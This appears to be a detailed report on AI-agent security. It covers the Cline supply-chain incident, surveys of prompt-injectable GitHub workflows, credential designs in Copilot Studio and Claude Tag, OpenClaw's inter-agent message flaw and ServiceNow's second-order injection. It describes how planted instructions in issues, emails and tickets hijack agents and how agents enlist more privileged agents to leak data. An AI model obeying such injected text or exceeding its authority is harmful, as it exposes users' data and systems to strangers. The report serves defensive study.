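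## The Cline incident: from a public issue to a published package

In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and the altered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. The thief probably got the token through another unattended agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up to answer bug reports from the public.

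The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the weakness and disclosed it in *Clinejection* eight days before the altered release. Rizwan (2026) gave Cline's own account in *Post-mortem* a week after the release.

### An agent that anyone could start

On most public GitHub repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to triage new issues by sorting them and giving a first reply. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. The workflow used claude-code-action, an Anthropic component separate from the GitHub trigger for Claude Code's scheduled tasks.

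By default, this component runs only for people with write access to the repository. Cline turned that check off, so a stranger could start an unattended turn by opening an issue. The stranger also wrote part of the agent's assignment, because the issue's title went straight into the prompt.

The agent could read, create and edit files, search the web, fetch pages and run shell commands. Khan thinks triage needed only file reading and a few GitHub commands.

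Cline had carefully limited the agent's GitHub token, which allowed it to read the code and write to issues but not to change the code. The only secret the agent could reach directly was its Claude API key. Anyone who checked only the agent's own credentials would have expected a hijacking to result in some unwanted comments and perhaps a large bill.

### A cache shared with the release job

Cline also published a test version every night at about 2am UTC. The nightly job was an ordinary script with no language model in it. It had access to tokens for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions.

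To save time, the nightly job reused third-party code from a cache, a store of files kept between jobs. GitHub lets every workflow on a repository's main branch read and write the same cache, even one that doesn't need it. Code running in the triage job could therefore plant files that the nightly job would later run with access to the publishing tokens. Khan says GitHub made such tampering much easier in November 2025 by changing how quickly it deletes old entries.

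The nightly tokens gave the same access as those for regular releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, so a token for Cline's test extension also worked for its main one. On npm, Cline used a single package for both the nightly and regular versions of its command-line program.

Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for regular releases had reduced the exposure. But that requirement was part of the release workflow, and anyone with the token could publish to npm without using the workflow. The altered version bypassed it. Likhith (2026) found, in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a report for the security vendor StepSecurity, that this version came directly from a user account, whereas earlier releases had come from the automated process.

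### How much of the route is proven

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude obeyed in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest hijacking rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. But that rate is an average over thousands of texts, and an attacker needs only one that works. Khan's text presented the harmful step as routine preparation for the agent's job.

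Nobody has shown publicly that the thief came in through the triage agent. Khan noticed that nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He considers the agent the most obvious way in but says he can't be sure. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the agent, but states as fact only that someone used the exposed token. The thief probably came in through the agent, since the weakness was open for 50 days and the techniques were public, but the evidence for that first step is circumstantial.

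### Where the chain could have broken

If the thief took this route, the attack depended on five permissions. Removing any one of them would have prevented the 17 February release.

| What happened | Permission that allowed it | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger started the agent | Any GitHub user could trigger it | Only people with write access could have tried |
| The agent ran the stranger's code | Shell access | A misleading reply or a wrong label |
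| The triage job tampered with the nightly job | The nightly job could load files from the shared cache | The planted files would never have run near the tokens |
| The nightly job's token worked for a regular release | The token covered the main npm package | Harm only to people who used the test version |
| The token still worked after the disclosure | Nobody had revoked it | An attempt to publish would have failed |

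Some of these permissions would have been easier to give up than others. Most people who report bugs in an open-source project lack write access, so limiting the agent to users who have it would have defeated the agent's purpose. The cache saved the nightly job some build time, but Khan reasonably considers that less important than the integrity of a release. Shell access is the hardest to defend because the agent could have done most of its work without it. Rizwan concedes that giving an agent shell access while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

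An agent's permissions can't be judged from its credentials alone. The agent in the Cline incident had a limited GitHub token and no right to publish anything, but its environment let it alter a job that could publish. A confused deputy usually misuses its own authority, and this one could also corrupt another program and use that program's authority.

### Six weeks of warnings and the wrong token

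Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January, through GitHub and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, tried to reach Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and sent a last email on 7 February, which got only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he had working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. It was mistaken, because staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had then checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

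At 3:26am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw during set-up. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later, but Cline didn't publish a clean version until 11:23am, so the altered one was available for about eight hours. A public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), followed on 19 February.

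Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, because one developer may download a package several times and automated build machines download packages too. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions, which had been installed about five million times.

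The two companies disagree about how bad this was. Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate program that posed no security risk, and says nobody took user data. Likhith says secretly installing it was dangerous because it can run commands and read credentials on the user's machine. His most alarming example, a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, is weak because the altered package fetched the latest version. But he is right that people had not agreed to install an agent with that much access. The harm was small mainly because of what the thief chose to install. The thief could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

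Cline has since permanently removed the triage agent and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Its release jobs no longer use the cache. Staff must now test that a revoked credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

The company also lists a new way of publishing to npm, in which GitHub vouches for each release and no long-lived token exists. Likhith's records show that GitHub already vouched for earlier releases, but the old token still worked. The improvement therefore came from removing the token. Rizwan doesn't mention Khan's other suggestion, a separate publishing identity for nightly versions, though Cline says it is re-evaluating all its automation credentials.

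### The same mistake elsewhere

Cline had reason to know of the risk, because Aikido Security, a vendor of code-scanning tools, had described the same pattern before Cline added its agent. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman warned that repositories on GitHub and GitLab were putting strangers' text into agents' prompts while giving the agents privileged tools. He called the setting that Cline would later use "extremely dangerous". Underhill (2025) covered the research in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* on 4 December, 17 days before Cline switched its agent on.

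Google had made a similar mistake in the repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The triage agent there had far fewer tools than Cline's and could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues. But it had access to secret keys, and issues are public, so a hijacked agent could publish the keys by editing an issue. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed it within four days.

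Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Outsiders can't check that figure because, CyberScoop reported, Aikido withheld some of its evidence while it worked with other companies.

A later survey, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, gives firmer numbers. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that use AI components, from 10,792 repositories. They built a program to trace text from strangers through each workflow, then reviewed its findings by hand. They judged 496 workflows exploitable, 343 of which were previously unknown cases. The 496 workflows were in 440 repositories, about 4% of the total.

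Most were less serious than Cline's. About 79% would let an attacker change something on GitHub, often only a label or a comment, and 62% involved running commands or other tools. Wang and colleagues did not establish how many could lead to a published release.

Their attempts to warn people suggest that Cline's silence was not unusual either. They prioritised 187 of the new cases for disclosure, but 102 of those repositories had no private channel for security reports. They had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper.

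The cases were concentrated in workflows whose AI component did not check who had started it:

| Component | Built-in check on who starts it | Workflows using it | Exploitable cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
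| Anthropic's claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two Anthropic components make the most useful comparison because both run Claude. The one without a check has a rate about 35 times higher, but the check can't explain the whole difference, since people use the components for different jobs. GitHub's ai-inference, for instance, usually returns text rather than acting as an agent, and the danger arises when a later script acts on that text. A faulty template that many repositories copied also inflates its number.

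Safe defaults protect far more repositories than advice does, because maintainers rarely add protection of their own. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows where a stranger's text could reach the model or a later script. A check built into the component blocked the attack in 335 of them. Maintainers had written an effective check into only 56, some of which also had the built-in one.

### What the makers changed

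Anthropic's and OpenAI's main components already blocked strangers by default in December 2025. Cline's agent was exposed because its maintainers overrode that default. OpenAI's component also removes the agent's administrator rights on the machine by default, and Daelman says a workflow using it is vulnerable only if its owner has weakened both safeguards.

After Wang and colleagues reported a flaw in an official example for run-gemini-cli, Google corrected the example and expanded its security guidance. More than 100 workflows had already adopted the example or something close to it. In May 2026, run-gemini-cli still had no built-in check on who started it.

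In late February 2026, GitHub corrected its template for summarising new issues. The old version inserted the model's answer into a shell command, so part of the answer could run as a command. The new version passes the answer as text. But repositories that have copied a template do not receive later corrections, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

GitHub also has its own format for such agents, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets the maintainer declare an agent's tools, permitted outputs and network access in one place. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues found in *GHAgentCI* (2026) that the format's share of newly added agent workflows rose from 0.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

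They also examined 9,265 agent workflows in use in October 2026. Of those started by issues or comments, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% declared what the agent's GitHub token could do. The other 81% weren't necessarily overprivileged, since they may have safe settings elsewhere, but the figures suggest that maintainers pay more attention to who may start an agent than to what it may do. Cline, by contrast, had restricted the token but let anyone start the agent.

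Restricting who can start the agent can't protect a project that wants it to review strangers' contributions. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents from four providers on live GitHub repositories, with no maintainer approving the runs. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst attacks placed instruction files in a proposed code change, and the agent loaded them as the project's own guidance before starting its review. The result for Google's agent does not describe its original configuration, because the researchers had changed its trigger to let it use the repository's secrets when it ran on outsiders' changes.

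They also tested the same attack routes in three simulated benchmarks. Of the 14 routes that had worked on live GitHub, the best simulator predicted four and the other two predicted none, because the simulators left out details of the real environment, such as credentials that a job leaves in its files. Cline's shared cache was one such detail, and a test of Claude's resistance to injection would not have revealed it.

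If a maintainer had to approve each run, they could block any of these attacks by refusing. But outsiders' contributions would then have to wait for a person, which is the delay the agent was meant to remove. If the maintainer approved a run without noticing the planted instructions, the agent would be as exposed as before.

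## Whose credentials an unattended run uses: Copilot Studio and Claude Tag

A workplace agent usually needs an account to open mail, files or a customer database. In a live session it can ask the user to sign in, but for a scheduled run someone must have supplied the account in advance. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, uses the account of the person who built the agent, called the maker. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent in Slack, uses accounts that an administrator set up for the agent. Claude Code's scheduled tasks are closer to Copilot Studio because they act under their owner's name.

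### Copilot Studio: the maker's account

A maker chooses an event to trigger the agent, such as a file arriving or a week passing, and defines the actions the agent can choose from. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* says that event triggers can use only the maker's credentials. For the agent to run without a person, any action that needs a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials. If an action is set to use the user's account, the agent sends a message asking for credentials and can't continue until someone answers.

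Other people may also be able to use the maker's account, because a published agent can chat with users as well as respond to events. Microsoft warns that these users may access data or take actions through the maker's credentials. *Add an event trigger* describes a warning that makers receive before publishing, because users might reach "data and systems they shouldn't".

Outsiders can try to use the account by writing text that ends up in a payload. Copilot Studio lets makers put instructions in the payload, next to the event data, whereas Claude Code keeps the two apart. An agent triggered by email may therefore receive its maker's instructions and a stranger's words in the same message. The agent can take only the actions it has been given, which limits the damage, but it takes them with the maker's access.

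Microsoft planned a feature, due on 2 June 2025, that would let each user of a shared agent supply their own credentials for its trigger, according to a notice reproduced in cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*. Microsoft's documentation still says that only the maker's credentials will work, so a company should test the feature before relying on it.

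Microsoft also has a setting that stops makers from putting their own credentials into an agent's tools. It entered preview in September 2025, with general release planned for August 2026, and it is off unless an administrator turns it on. When it is on, each user must sign in when the agent needs a tool. That protects the maker's data when colleagues chat with the agent, but it would probably stop an unattended run at the first tool that needs an account.

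### Claude Tag: accounts for the agent

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and still labels a beta, lets someone give Claude a task by mentioning it in a Slack channel. The agent works in a thread under the message, but it doesn't use that person's account. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that agents increasingly work after the person who asked has logged off, and that several people may direct the agent at once, so no one person's permissions are always right.

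An administrator instead gives Claude service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and decides which channels can use them. Claude's Slack messages come from the Claude app and its pull requests from the Claude GitHub App, and it has a separate account in each other service. Anthropic keeps the keys to these accounts outside the sandbox where Claude works. A network layer called Agent Proxy adds the right key to a request as it leaves, if the administrator has allowed the destination. A hijacked agent therefore has no key to copy, but it can still misuse the account through any request the proxy allows.

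Anthropic calls unattended work in Claude Tag a routine. A routine may be a scheduled report or a watch on another channel. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine has the same permissions as a request typed in its channel, and anyone in the channel can edit or disable it. A routine keeps running if its creator leaves the company, but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel.

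### When Claude may use a person's own accounts

At first, Claude could not use personal connectors, which people add to their own Claude accounts, in channels. In June, Anthropic said that a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents". Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* records that the company then let a limited number of organisations use personal connectors there. They are now on for every organisation on the Team plan. Administrators can manage individual connectors, but no setting turns off personal connectors for a whole organisation.

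In a channel, Claude may use a person's connectors only for requests that person made. If a manager asks for a free slot on her calendar, Claude can offer to look. If a colleague asks for a free slot on the manager's calendar, Claude can offer to use the colleague's calendar but can't use the manager's. Routines and other work that Claude starts on its own in a channel never use anyone's personal connectors, including those of the person who created the routine.

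The first time a task needs one of these connectors, Claude shows the requester a private prompt. She can refuse, or choose "Allow with review", which starts the work but holds every result until she approves it. If she chooses "Allow", Claude posts results directly unless an automated check flags something sensitive, such as a password, medical information or someone's pay. She can save either kind of permission for future tasks in every channel. With "Allow" saved, she could make a request and leave, and Claude could read her mail and post a summary while she was away. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can prevent Claude from posting without her approval by requiring review of every result.

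Anthropic calls the automated check "a screen, not a guarantee". It doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester, so it may let through an innocuous-looking paragraph from a restricted document. Even full review covers only what Claude posts to the channel. Claude uses the connectors before it has a result to show, so if one can send email, a message might go out before the requester has anything to review.

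Anyone in the channel can normally redirect Claude by replying, but while Claude is using someone's connectors, Anthropic has it treat other people's messages as information, not as instructions. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of supplier emails and a colleague replies, "Include anything about redundancies." Claude can read the reply but shouldn't act on it. If the colleague makes a separate request, Claude uses the channel's accounts for it.

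The limit on separate requests is the more dependable protection, because software can check which Slack user made a request before letting the request use a connector. The model itself has to keep the colleague's remark, or instructions hidden in the emails, from influencing the manager's own task, and Anthropic says only that Claude is designed to resist such redirection.

### A weekly report from a manager's mailbox

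Suppose a sales manager wants a summary of the customer complaints in her mailbox posted to her team's channel every Friday at 3pm.

In Copilot Studio, a user can build an agent with a weekly trigger, an action that reads her mail and another that posts a report. The agent runs under her account while she is away. If her assistant builds the agent, it runs under his account and can't open her mailbox unless he already has access.

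In Claude Tag, she can create a routine in the channel, but the routine can't use her email connector. It can still summarise complaints that people have posted in Slack. To include her mail, she could ask for the report herself each Friday, or an administrator could give Claude a service account that can read the mailbox.

| Set-up | Does the Friday report run? | What could an instruction planted in an email reach? | Account in the mail service's log |
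|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio with the manager's credentials | Yes | All the agent's actions, with her access | Probably the manager's |
| Copilot Studio with a sign-in at run time | No, it stops to ask for credentials | Nothing, because the agent can't read the email | None |
| Claude Tag routine without a mail account | Only the part based on Slack and the channel's connectors | Nothing, because the agent can't read the email | None |
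| Claude Tag when the manager asks each week | Only when she asks and allows it | Her connectors, for that task | The manager's |
| Claude Tag routine with a service account for the mailbox | Yes | The mailbox and the channel's other connectors | The service account |

Suppose a complaint contains a planted instruction to add the manager's recent emails about pay to the report. The Copilot Studio agent could do this using only its two actions, and nobody would see the report before it went to the team. Claude might also obey if the manager had asked for the report herself, but under "Allow with review" she would see the report before it was sent.

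The service account makes the report automatic again, but it lets everyone in the channel ask Claude about the manager's mail at any time. It would be safer to forward only the complaints to a separate mailbox and give Claude read access to that one. Anthropic gives similar advice. A connector has no setting for which folders Claude may open, so an administrator has to limit the account itself.

The manager could probably schedule the report in a direct message and then share it herself, since the ban on personal connectors applies to channels. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, people can set up routines in direct messages, where Claude works with the user's own account. The report would then run unattended with her personal credentials, though in a conversation that only she can see. Such a routine can outlast her Slack account, because it keeps running until the company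 removes her from its Claude organisation.

### Whose name the log shows

If the agent uses the manager's credentials, the mail service's log will probably show that she opened her mailbox at 3pm on Friday, even if she was on a plane at the time. An investigator could compare that log with Copilot Studio's Activity page, which records triggers and the agent's reactions step by step.

An investigator can see from a service account's name that the agent acted, but not who asked it to. Claude's pull requests link to the Slack thread where the work began. When someone in a thread asks Claude to post in another channel, Anthropic adds a line to the post naming whoever last addressed Claude in that thread. That may not be the person who made the original request, because anyone can join the thread and redirect the work.

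Anthropic also keeps transcripts that record who sent each message, but administrators have no page or export showing the individual messages people send Claude. Their activity page lists scheduled work and network events, so they may have to match its entries to a Slack thread to find out who asked for something.

### Access shared by everyone in the channel

Service accounts keep routines out of people's private mailboxes, but they give every member of a channel the same access through Claude. Anthropic accepts that someone who can't open a code repository can have Claude read it for them if the channel has access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of a product manager who has the agent undo a software release that he couldn't undo himself, and calls this a confused deputy problem.

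That description fits if the administrator had engineers in mind and the product manager joined the channel later. If the administrator meant every member to have this power, the agent isn't confused about anyone's authority, because the company has given the product manager a new permission, perhaps without telling the people who manage its release system.

Tenable, a security vendor that works with Anthropic, treats channel membership as part of access control in *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). It advises companies to review who is in a channel together with what Claude can do there, and to use each person's own credentials where the work allows it. It also notes that shared accounts have the advantage of preventing users from bringing their own greater privileges into the channel, so a request from the head of engineering can do no more than one from an intern.

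Tenable sent its findings to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining how access works, and two days later said it had passed Tenable's comments on the set-up process to its product team.

Tenable says that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the sign-in of the administrator who connected them. This makes the service accounts seem less separate from people than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic tells administrators to sign in with an account made for Claude. If an administrator uses a personal login instead, the problem with maker's credentials recurs, because everyone in the channel can use that person's files through Claude, and Drive's log will probably show the administrator's name.

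Access is broad by default. Anyone in the company's Slack workspace can use Claude in the channels it has joined, even without a Claude account. The first connector an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page works in every channel as soon as it is saved. Anthropic warns that anyone can join a public channel in most workspaces, so powerful accounts belong in private channels. Administrators can also assign accounts by channel name. Anyone who can rename a channel may then be able to give it more access.

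Anthropic provides ways to narrow this. Claude is off by default in channels that include guests. An administrator can give each channel different accounts, or let a connector read data but not delete it. On the Enterprise plan, a company can restrict Claude to people with certain roles, but it can't set a list of who may use Claude in a given channel. A channel's written instructions don't enforce such a list, since Anthropic describes them as guidance that Claude reads.

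The role restriction has also become weaker in one respect. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* said that Claude would not receive the text of replies from people without permission to use it. Claude now receives that text, marked as coming from someone who can't use Claude, and may read it as context. This makes conversations easier to follow, but it also lets a restricted member write instructions that the agent might follow.

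In June, Anthropic said it planned a further check, under which Claude would act only if both the channel and the person asking had permission. This would stop the product manager from undoing a release with a live request. It is less clear how the check would work for a routine, since nobody is asking when it runs. Anthropic could check the creator's permissions, but anyone in the channel can edit a routine. Unless Anthropic also checked the permissions of whoever edited it, the product manager could change an engineer's routine so that it undid the release.

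## When one agent's output becomes another's order: OpenClaw and ServiceNow

In February 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a flaw that let an agent's message pass as one from the owner. An OpenClaw agent can use a tool called `sessions_send` to put a message into another session, which starts a turn there. The Gateway saved these messages with the role "user" and no record of their source, so neither the receiving agent nor a program that read the conversation later could tell them from messages a person had typed.

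A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. "User" normally marks what the person wrote, and "assistant" marks the model's own replies. Developers train models to do what the user asks, so a model is likely to follow instructions that appear in the user role.

CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, describes the flaw as a kind of confused deputy. The flaw could undermine the restricted reader that OpenClaw recommends for summarising untrusted mail. If a stranger's request remained in the summary and the reader sent it on with `sessions_send`, the main agent received it as if it came from the owner.

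GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) scores the flaw 7.1 out of 10 (high). The score is based on an attacker who already has some access, and on harm that comes more from what the receiving agent changes than from what it reveals. The flaw affects all versions up to and including 2026.2.12 and is fixed in 2026.2.13. The advisory links to the release page for 2026.2.12, which could suggest that the fix is in that version, but OpenClaw's notes for that release don't list it, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455* (2026) also gives 2026.2.13 as the fixed version.

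### A new label and the old role

OpenClaw's fix attaches a provenance record to every message that one session sends another. The record marks the message as coming from another session and can name that session, its channel and the tool that sent it. The Gateway writes the record when it saves the message, so the sending agent can't leave it out. Messages saved before the upgrade have no record and would presumably still look like the owner's.

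OpenClaw kept the role as "user" for compatibility with model providers. The usual roles don't include one for another agent.

Software can check the record reliably. Suppose a program searches old conversations for the owner's preferences and finds a message saying that the owner wants every invoice paid the same day. Before the fix, the program had no way to detect that another bot wrote the message. OpenClaw has updated its own memory functions to check the record, but a plug-in that checks only the role will still treat the bot's message as the owner's. The advisory therefore warns developers not to rely on the role alone to decide who has authority.

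The model gets a short marker in front of the message text. According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, by June the marker also included a statement that the message did not come from the user. OpenClaw says the receiving agent "should treat" such messages as data that arrived through a tool. Like the wrapper around webhook payloads, the marker helps only if the model acts on it.

An agent that treated every message only as data couldn't do any work for another agent. In February, the *Session Tools* documentation had called the same messages "routed agent instructions", which is closer to how people use them. The model has to decide which requests from other agents are reasonable, and the marker at least shows it that the owner didn't write them.

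The record identifies only the latest sender. If the reader agent passes on a request from a stranger's email, the record correctly names the reader agent but doesn't mention the stranger.

### Who may send, and how long they may go on

OpenClaw has two settings that control which sessions an agent can contact. In February, the default let an agent reach only its current session and any helper sessions it had started. To let it message another agent, the owner had to widen the session visibility setting and turn on agent-to-agent access, which has an allowlist of agents.

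A separate allowlist controls which agents' identities an agent can use when it starts a helper. By default it can use only its own, but the owner can allow others. A helper started under another agent's identity works with that agent's tools, so an owner who tightens the message allowlist but forgets the helper allowlist may leave a way around the message restrictions.

OpenClaw also limits how long two agents can keep replying to each other after the receiving agent's first answer. The default limit is five rounds, which the owner could lower to zero or, by June, raise to 20. This stops two bots from exchanging messages all night at the owner's expense, but it does little about a harmful request. The receiver runs a full turn with its tools before the reply rounds begin, so it can do whatever the first message asked even when the limit is zero.

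The allowlist is a stronger control because the Gateway can refuse a message before any model reads it, but it does not show where an approved sender got its text.

### A household's private email

The owner of a ten-agent OpenClaw set-up describes an incident in *Agent-to-Agent Communications*. The main agent handles the owner's messages and can read private email. Other agents, with fewer tools, chat with relatives and groups. One of these restricted agents sent a request to the main agent, which ran a mail command for it, and the contents of private emails ended up in the restricted agent's session.

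The owner turned messaging off and later turned it back on with more controls. Restricted agents can now run only listed commands unless the owner approves others over Telegram. They have no mail tools, can't start helpers, and can't list other sessions or read their transcripts.

The owner says the limits on commands and tools both block the original route. That seems wrong, because the restricted agent used the main agent's mail tools, and the main agent can still read the mail. The protections on that route are the provenance label and written privacy rules that both agents are supposed to follow. The owner concedes that a restricted agent could still prompt the main agent to share private data, but rates the risk as low.

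The tests don't settle the matter either. The owner ran eight in March 2026, and all passed. Three were attempts to get private mail through the main agent, and in each the restricted agent refused to send the request. This is encouraging, but the main agent never had to refuse anything, because the only message that reached it was a request for the date.

The owner also argues that a relative could always text and ask for the same information, but then a person would decide what to share. It would be safer to have software withhold the mail tools whenever another agent starts the turn. Some designs extend this approach by enforcing labels outside the model.

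### A message that can't approve anything

Anthropic added messages between Claude Code sessions in early August 2026, according to its *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Anthropic labels these messages, and its *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that they never count as the user's consent, just as a saved prompt in a scheduled task doesn't. If the receiving session lacks a permission, it has to ask the user, as it would for any other work.

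Anthropic also instructs Claude never to ask another session for something its own session has blocked. This rule addresses the confused deputy problem, but it works only if the sending model follows it. The consent rule is firmer, but it doesn't limit what the receiving session can already do without asking.

A user can set a session to accept messages from other sessions, hold them or refuse them. If the user hasn't chosen a setting, Claude Code compares how the two sessions handle permissions. It normally delivers a message if both skip permission prompts or neither does, and otherwise holds it for approval. A session that runs without a screen can't show an approval prompt, so by default a held message expires after five minutes. A user who wants an unattended session to take every message has to set it to accept them.

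Claude Code limits how fast one sender's messages can arrive and drops identical repeats, so that a loop between two sessions should stop on its own. It does not set a fixed number of reply rounds.

### Now Assist: an agent that enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records, and Now Assist is its AI platform. When a Now Assist agent's task requires another agent, a component called the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable one.

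Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for such platforms, found that an attacker could exploit this search. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then acted as a low-level user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted an instruction in his own ticket.

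When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, it enlisted the second agent, which read a ticket the low-level user wasn't allowed to see and copied its contents into the user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

The attack worked because agents in Now Assist normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, so the low-level user's instruction ran with the administrator's privileges. Under the rule of thumb David C passed on, the agents would have dropped to the ticket author's privileges while handling his text, and the record agent could not have opened the other ticket.

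Three default settings made the two agents available to each other:

- **Model:** Both of the language models on offer supported agent discovery.
- **Team:** Agents deployed to the same chat experience joined the same team automatically, and agents on a team can call on each other.
- **Discovery:** Publishing an agent also made it discoverable.

An administrator could therefore connect a harmless summarising agent to a powerful one that edits records without intending to. Costello recommends small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. A planted instruction can still mislead an agent, but that agent can't recruit others from outside its team.

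Costello also recommends supervised mode, in which a user reviews each action before it happens, for any tool that changes records or sends email. The administrator could then have noticed that a request for a summary had turned into an edit. Costello says the attacks succeed only when tools run without such review. That is probably too strong, since a busy administrator can approve a bad edit, but one who reads the proposed action has a good chance of stopping it. This safeguard is unavailable during an unattended turn because no one is there to review the actions.

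One system setting, off by default, can undo supervised mode. If a company turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked for review.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company did not plan to change the system. Costello partly agreed, saying in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options.

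ServiceNow's defaults are hard to defend, even though the company has a point that customers can configure all this and that an administrator usually wants an agent to have an administrator's access. AppOmni says that users often don't realise their agents share a team, and people rarely tighten a setting they don't know about. Requiring an administrator to choose which agents may work together would take a few minutes at set-up. AppOmni sells a product that watches for these attacks, so it has something to gain from raising the alarm, but customers can follow its main advice using only ServiceNow's own settings.

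### Three approved contacts

Now Assist chose the second agent by itself. A company that approves every contact between its bots can run into the same problem.

Suppose a software company has three agents that run unattended. A triage bot reads bug reports that anyone can post, replies to them, and tells a planning bot about the serious ones. The planning bot keeps the team's task list and tells a deployment bot when a change should go live. The deployment bot can install a new version of the company's service or restore an old one. It accepts messages only from the planning bot, which accepts them only from the triage bot and the staff.

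A stranger posts a detailed but false report that the latest version deletes customers' files, and adds that the previous version was fine. The triage bot marks the report as urgent and passes it on. The planning bot sees a risk of data loss and schedules a rollback to the previous version, and the deployment bot carries it out. The previous version has a security hole that the latest one fixed, and the stranger can now exploit it.

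The company had approved every contact in this chain. The deployment bot would have refused a message from the stranger, but it never received one. The report worked without a hidden command, as the forged alert did in the Claude Code example.

OpenClaw's provenance label wouldn't have helped much. It would have correctly identified the message as coming from the planning bot, whose messages the company had told the deployment bot to accept. To judge the request properly, the deployment bot would need to know that the request was based entirely on one unverified public report. The planning bot might mention that in its message, or leave it out when it turned the report into a task.

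### Working out what a source can reach

A company can find such chains by mapping its agents as a network. One agent links to another if text it produces can end up in the other's input, whether through a message, a shared file or a shared task list. A source, such as a public issue page or an inbox, links to every agent that reads it.

To find out what a source can reach, start with the agents that read it. Add every agent that receives text from those, then every agent that receives text from the new ones, and continue until there are none left to add. If R(*s*) is the resulting set of agents for a source *s*, and P(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* has, then

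reach(*s*) = the union of P(*a*) for every agent *a* in R(*s*)

A source's possible reach is everything that any agent downstream of it is allowed to do. In the example, all three bots are downstream of the public issue page, so its possible reach includes the deployment bot's control of the live service. In Costello's test, a user's ticket reached the record agent, which had the permissions of the administrator who had started the work.

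Agents' combined permissions can be more dangerous than any one agent's. An agent that can read private mail but not send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that can post in public but has no access to secrets. But if the two can exchange text, a stranger may be able to get private mail posted in public.

The rule identifies what is possible but not how likely it is. Suppose each of the three bots has a 30% chance of accepting the false report and acting on it. The chance that the report gets through all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. With a hundred independent attempts, the stranger would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The 30% is invented, though researchers have begun to measure how well instructions survive being passed between bots. Repeating the same text would succeed less often than independent attempts, as it did in CAISI's injection tests.

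### Removing a link or a permission

The rule also helps a company decide where to cut. Each row below makes a single change to the chain.

| Change | What the report's author could still influence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to reports, the task list and the live service | None |
| The triage bot can no longer reply to reports | The task list and the live service | People who report bugs get no quick answer |
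| The triage bot can no longer message the planning bot | Replies to reports | Staff must copy real bugs into the task list |
| The planning bot can no longer message the deployment bot | Replies to reports and the task list | Staff must start every deployment |
| The deployment bot can prepare a change but not make it live | Replies to reports, the task list and a prepared change | Urgent repairs wait for approval |

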